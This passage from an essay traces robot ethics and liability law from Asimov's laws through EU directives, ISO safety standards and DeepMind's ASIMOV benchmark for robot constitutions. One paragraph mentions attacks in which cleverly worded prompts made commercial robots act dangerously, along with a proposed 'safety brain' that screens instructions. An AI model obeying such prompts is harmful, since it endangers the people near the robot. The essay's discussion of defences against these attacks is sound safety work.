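A month before the Stanford conference, Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, wrote a newspaper column, *Minding The Machines* (Kerr, 2007), about South Korea's plan for a robot ethics charter. The government wanted guidelines for makers, users and "the robots themselves". Kerr replied that even Asimov's laws constrain the people who build robots, not the robots. He also suspected that the charter had more to do with creating an export market and coping with a low birth rate than with ethics, and he asked whether robots were the right answer to a low birth rate. Weng, Chen and Sun's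 scheme does not address that question, since neither a design standard nor safety intelligence helps a hospital decide whether to buy a robot. They drew on Kerr's column in 2009 but left out that he was "an adamant believer in the general project of roboethics".

Robin Murphy, who builds rescue robots at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, an expert on automation safety, rewrote Asimov's laws. Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) sets out their version. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards. The robot must respond to people as their roles require. It must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can pass control smoothly to a person. Woods gave the example of a robot that won't drive off a ledge unless somebody needs it to.

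An observation by Murphy and Woods complicates the case for legal machine language. Engineers have known since the 1960s how to make a robot refuse a driver's dangerous command, such as steering into an obstacle, and by the late 1980s they could give robots something like reflexes. Murphy and Woods thought makers often left these out because the extra sensors cost money and customers did not expect trouble. If so, makers already had the technology and needed an obligation to use it. Murphy blamed a software culture with little experience of liability. In *Science Fiction's Robotics Laws Need Reality Check*, she said, "If you make something it's your problem."

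The IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) objects that the rewritten laws still assume a robot can make moral decisions. This is a fair criticism of the rule about roles, which requires a robot to work out who somebody is and what that person may ask for. It does not apply to the rule about deployment, because a hospital manager can follow that rule without the robot's help.

Officials mostly agreed with Kerr and Murphy. SCL's *Res Robotica! Liability and Driverless Vehicles* recounts that a 2010 meeting of two British research councils produced principles for "designers, builders and users of robots". In 2016 a draft report for the European Parliament treated Asimov's laws as directed at designers, producers and operators. The press focused more on the idea of robots as "electronic persons", though Robohub's *Law-abiding robots?* (2016) found the report much more sedate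 than the coverage.

The writer of the Foresight Institute comment on the 2009 article had a different objection. He was pleased to see open texture discussed, having met the point nowhere else except in his own book, *Beyond AI*, but he cared more about whether machines would work as intended. Ensuring that would not have saved Kenji Urada or the American die-casting operator, because both robots were running normally, though it is a sensible priority for an engineer with a limited budget.

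### Could standards stretch?

In *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe*, written for a European Union research project, Nagenborg, Capurro and two colleagues (2008) doubted that robots needed a new branch of law yet. They listed the rules that already applied, including directives on defective products (1985), product safety (2001) and machinery (2006). The machinery directive required makers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and, if ordinary people were going to operate a machine, to provide instructions that suited their general education.

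Yet they agreed with the Stanford paper that keeping people and robots apart would not be enough. They quoted German researchers who thought it was sometimes impossible to keep people from touching a robot, and they asked whether the rules suited "mixed-human-machine-teams". They disagreed with the Stanford paper over whether lawmakers could repair the existing rules.

Developments since then favour repair. In 2014 ISO published ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, which covers mobile servants, machines that assist a person's movements and machines that carry people. It requires makers of robots that make their own decisions to ensure that a wrong decision does not create an unacceptable risk. They can do this by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the harm from wrong ones. ISO's revision extends the standard from personal care robots to service robots.

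Limiting the harm is the more useful option for an assessor, as it was with the factory speed limits. But harm can be limited only so much when a robot has to be strong, and ISO 13482 does not cover medical robots, which fall under other rules.

Factory standards also changed. A 2016 ISO specification limited the pressure and force a robot arm could apply to each part of a person's body, so that the two could share a workspace and even touch. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main factory standard, absorbed that material. These limits come close to what legal machine language needed, since they turn "do not hurt the worker" into numbers that a sensor can check. A committee of engineers produced them through the ordinary standards process, without a new legal category for robots.

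Safety rules are harder to write for machines that learn. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces the 2006 directive from January 2027, requires makers to consider how a machine's behaviour may evolve after it goes on sale. If a machine relies on self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, the maker must involve an independent body in certifying it. This is about as near as European law has come to regulating safety intelligence. It partly answers the old complaint that a regulator had nothing to put in a rule, although the independent body must still decide how much testing is enough for software that can change.

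*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) criticises current standards for concentrating on hardware and calls for a wider view of safety that includes psychological and social harm and attacks on a robot's software. The criticism has some merit for home robots, which can frighten or mislead people without touching them. But these harms are much harder to measure than pressure on a forearm, so a standard that covered all of them might be one that no robot could fail.

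The extension took time. ISO 13482 appeared seven years after the Stanford paper, and European rules for safety systems that learn come almost twenty years after it. The delay was tolerable because the robots spread slowly.

### Who pays when the robot has learned

Nagenborg and colleagues started from the principle that developers and producers must always carry at least part of the responsibility for a machine's misbehaviour, even if the machine merely looks autonomous to its users. The professional codes of ethics for developers and producers required this. For robots that learn, Nagenborg and colleagues borrowed a proposal from the same German researchers that the robot's keeper should have to prove his or her innocence after an accident. A keeper who had followed the instructions might be able to do this, and the producer would then be responsible for the damage.

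The practical argument for this is that an injured passer-by knows nothing about how the robot was trained or maintained, while its keeper at least knows how it was used. Nagenborg and colleagues also suggested fitting robots with a "black box" recorder for an expert body to examine. They compared robots with dogs, whose keepers in Germany can be responsible for a road accident even when the dog only startled a driver.

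Existing law had already dealt with some machines of this kind. German patients sued over Robodoc, a surgical robot, after learning that the operation was riskier than they had thought. In June 2006 the Federal Court of Justice rejected their claim for compensation but criticised the lack of information. The dispute was about what doctors must tell patients, a question already familiar to courts. In 1975 and 1981, American courts had held that a pilot might be negligent for failing to use the autopilot in a crisis.

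The weak point is asking the keeper to prove that she followed a manual. A hospital can keep records and train its staff, but at home the keeper may be the frail person the robot was bought to help, and asking this of her seems harsh.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in a 2007 workshop paper on robots and legal responsibility that existing law could divide fault among several people and companies. Courts routinely do this, for instance when a badly made ladder collapses under someone who was also using it carelessly. In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, he proposed treating robots as "socio-technical systems", meaning the machine together with the people who design and use it. He conceded that some cases would be hard, but wrote in Stanford CIS's *Legal Issues with Robots* that product liability mostly "applies to these systems as it always has".

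Asaro later became more doubtful. In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2016), he called the traditional approaches inadequate because two problems occur together. Product liability depends heavily on what a maker could have foreseen. Asaro noted that engineers could still test behaviour learned before sale, as they would any other product, but a system that goes on learning afterwards may do things that nobody could have foreseen. The law could manage this unpredictability if it could hold whoever introduced it responsible, but a robot can also act without an operator, and the robot itself cannot be sued.

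One remedy is strict liability, which makes a chosen party pay whether or not it was at fault, as the law does with the owner of a tiger. Asaro worried that it would slow the adoption of useful robots and leave the field to large companies that could bear the risk. His concern about small makers is reasonable, though insurance might help. But if nobody will insure a robot that keeps learning in a house with children, that may be a good reason not to sell it yet.

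Other lawyers have proposed middle courses that do not require the robot to be a "third existence". Pagallo (2011) found fairly strong agreement about liability for the robots then in use, but wanted the law to recognise some robot acts as a new source of responsibility for others' behaviour, somewhat as employers are responsible for their staff. *Forms of Robot Liability*, a chapter on criminal law, argues that punishing robots is neither coherent nor practical at present, and proposes extending the responsibility of the corporations that control them.

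The EU's Directive 2024/2853 replaces its 1985 product liability rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A maker cannot avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory if the defect came from software or updates still under the maker's control. A court can presume a defect, or its link to the injury, when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, and the maker can try to rebut the presumption.

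This deals with much of Asaro's problem, because the maker remains liable for what its product learns. But a gap remains where he identified one, because a maker can still defend itself by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. Lawyers will probably argue over whether a robot's odd new behaviour was undiscoverable or whether the maker should not have let it go on learning. No court has yet decided such a case under the new rules.

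The directive does little about keepers. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have eased claims based on fault, including some against businesses that use AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames a care home for misusing a robot must therefore rely on national law. Europe has shifted the burden of proof, as Nagenborg and colleagues wanted, but towards the maker.

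### Robots that read their rules

The argument for legal machine language depended on how hard it was to get a robot to act on an ordinary sentence. In 2009 roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws for the same reason: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Google DeepMind's *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* quotes this remark and shows how much has changed. Robots now take spoken instructions through large AI models trained on text and images, and makers can give these models rules in English.

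DeepMind's researchers call a set of these rules a constitution. They produced theirs from examples rather than broad principles. They had one model suggest dangerous changes to ordinary photographs of homes and offices, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and another model redraw the pictures. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for each new scene, along with rules to prevent the bad ones. For a separate set of questions, the researchers used 338,265 injury cases from American hospitals in 2023.

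The resulting ASIMOV benchmark contains almost three million instructions, nearly all of them for training. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels. Given a situation and an instruction, the model classifies whether the instruction breaks the constitution, and the researchers compare its answer with people's judgement of whether the instruction is undesirable. With the best generated constitution, the two agreed 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or with one written by people.

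The researchers also used a model to revise rules automatically. The model invents a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, amends the rule to cover it, and repeats. This raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. One of their examples resembles Weng, Chen and Sun's puzzle about the surgeon. A robot that takes Asimov's First Law literally may refuse to perform a life-saving operation because it would have to cut the patient. Under the amended law, the robot should minimise harm, so it can operate.

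Natural language is no longer the barrier it was in 2009. The authors also undervalued an advantage of writing rules in English. A nurse or a judge can read such a rule and object to it, but would struggle to do the same with several hundred pressure settings.

Still, 84.3% means that the model's judgments differed from people's in about one case in six. Some of those cases may be matters of taste, since the labels record what people find undesirable, not only what would injure someone. But no factory would accept an emergency stop that failed one time in six. DeepMind's researchers say that the constitutions are for research only and are not meant for uses that require safety guarantees. They also cite work in which attackers used cleverly worded prompts to make commercial robots behave dangerously. One of their constitutions resisted every example of this attack that they tried, which is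 encouraging but doesn't prove that it would resist others.

They proposed a remedy that resembles safety intelligence, a separate, protected "safety brain" that would check each instruction from the robot's main system before it reached the body. They did not build it. The design keeps doing the job separate from restricting how it is done, which was the best feature of the 2009 definition, but the restrictions would be written in English.

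*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a Google model that reasons about safety in language before acting and calls on lower-level systems, somewhat like reflexes, for tasks such as avoiding collisions. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, which added video and tested whether models stay within physical limits. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, the new version exposed three gaps: models understood danger better in text than in video or action, none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body, and the small models that run on a robot did worse than large ones in a data centre.

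Those gaps are a good reason to keep the 2008 reflexes. A care robot holding a patient cannot wait for a distant computer to respond, and it may have information that falls are dangerous without any measurement of how hard its own hand is squeezing. Language helps more with working out what the people in the room are trying to do, which the sensors could not determine.

Google's Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, came with a further test called ASIMOV-Agentic. *ARC* treats that test as necessary but insufficient, because the test examines the AI model but does not certify the whole robot or settle what the robot may do at a particular site. A hospital, for example, would still have to decide whether the robot may enter the children's ward.

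### Where Weng's own work went

Weng's work became somewhat more practical. In 2015 he and three roboticists published a study of Japan's *tokku*, special zones where developers can test robots under adjusted rules. The first robot zone opened in Fukuoka in 2003. Between 2004 and 2007, researchers from Waseda University took two-legged robots onto public roads there, which raised a problem under traffic law because a walking robot is not clearly a pedestrian or a vehicle.

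The zones let officials find such problems while the robots are few and supervised. This approach is much closer to the Robot Policy Council's preference for trials and accident data than to the paper's talk of a legal crisis. It also suits open-texture risk rather well, because a trial on a real pavement can reveal encounters that planners would not have foreseen. However, a test zone is still a small, supervised sample of the world, as the Aichi Expo was.

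Weng also co-edited a 2024 Cambridge handbook on the law of human–robot interaction. Its chapter *What Will Robot Laws Look Like?* returns to the contrast between Asimov's laws, written in ordinary language, and the code that controls a robot. The publisher's page names Weng and Ugo Pagallo, but both edited the volume and may be named only as editors, so the chapter is not safe evidence of Weng's own views.

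The chapter shows how the question has changed. It predicts that lawyers will translate human laws into code so that the same rule exists in both forms, a task it describes as difficult. It predicts that they will also translate a robot's actions back into human language, which the 2008 plan for wordless reflexes did not emphasise. For example, if a robot injures a patient, pressure readings may show when it tightened its grip, but the patient's lawyer will also want to know why.
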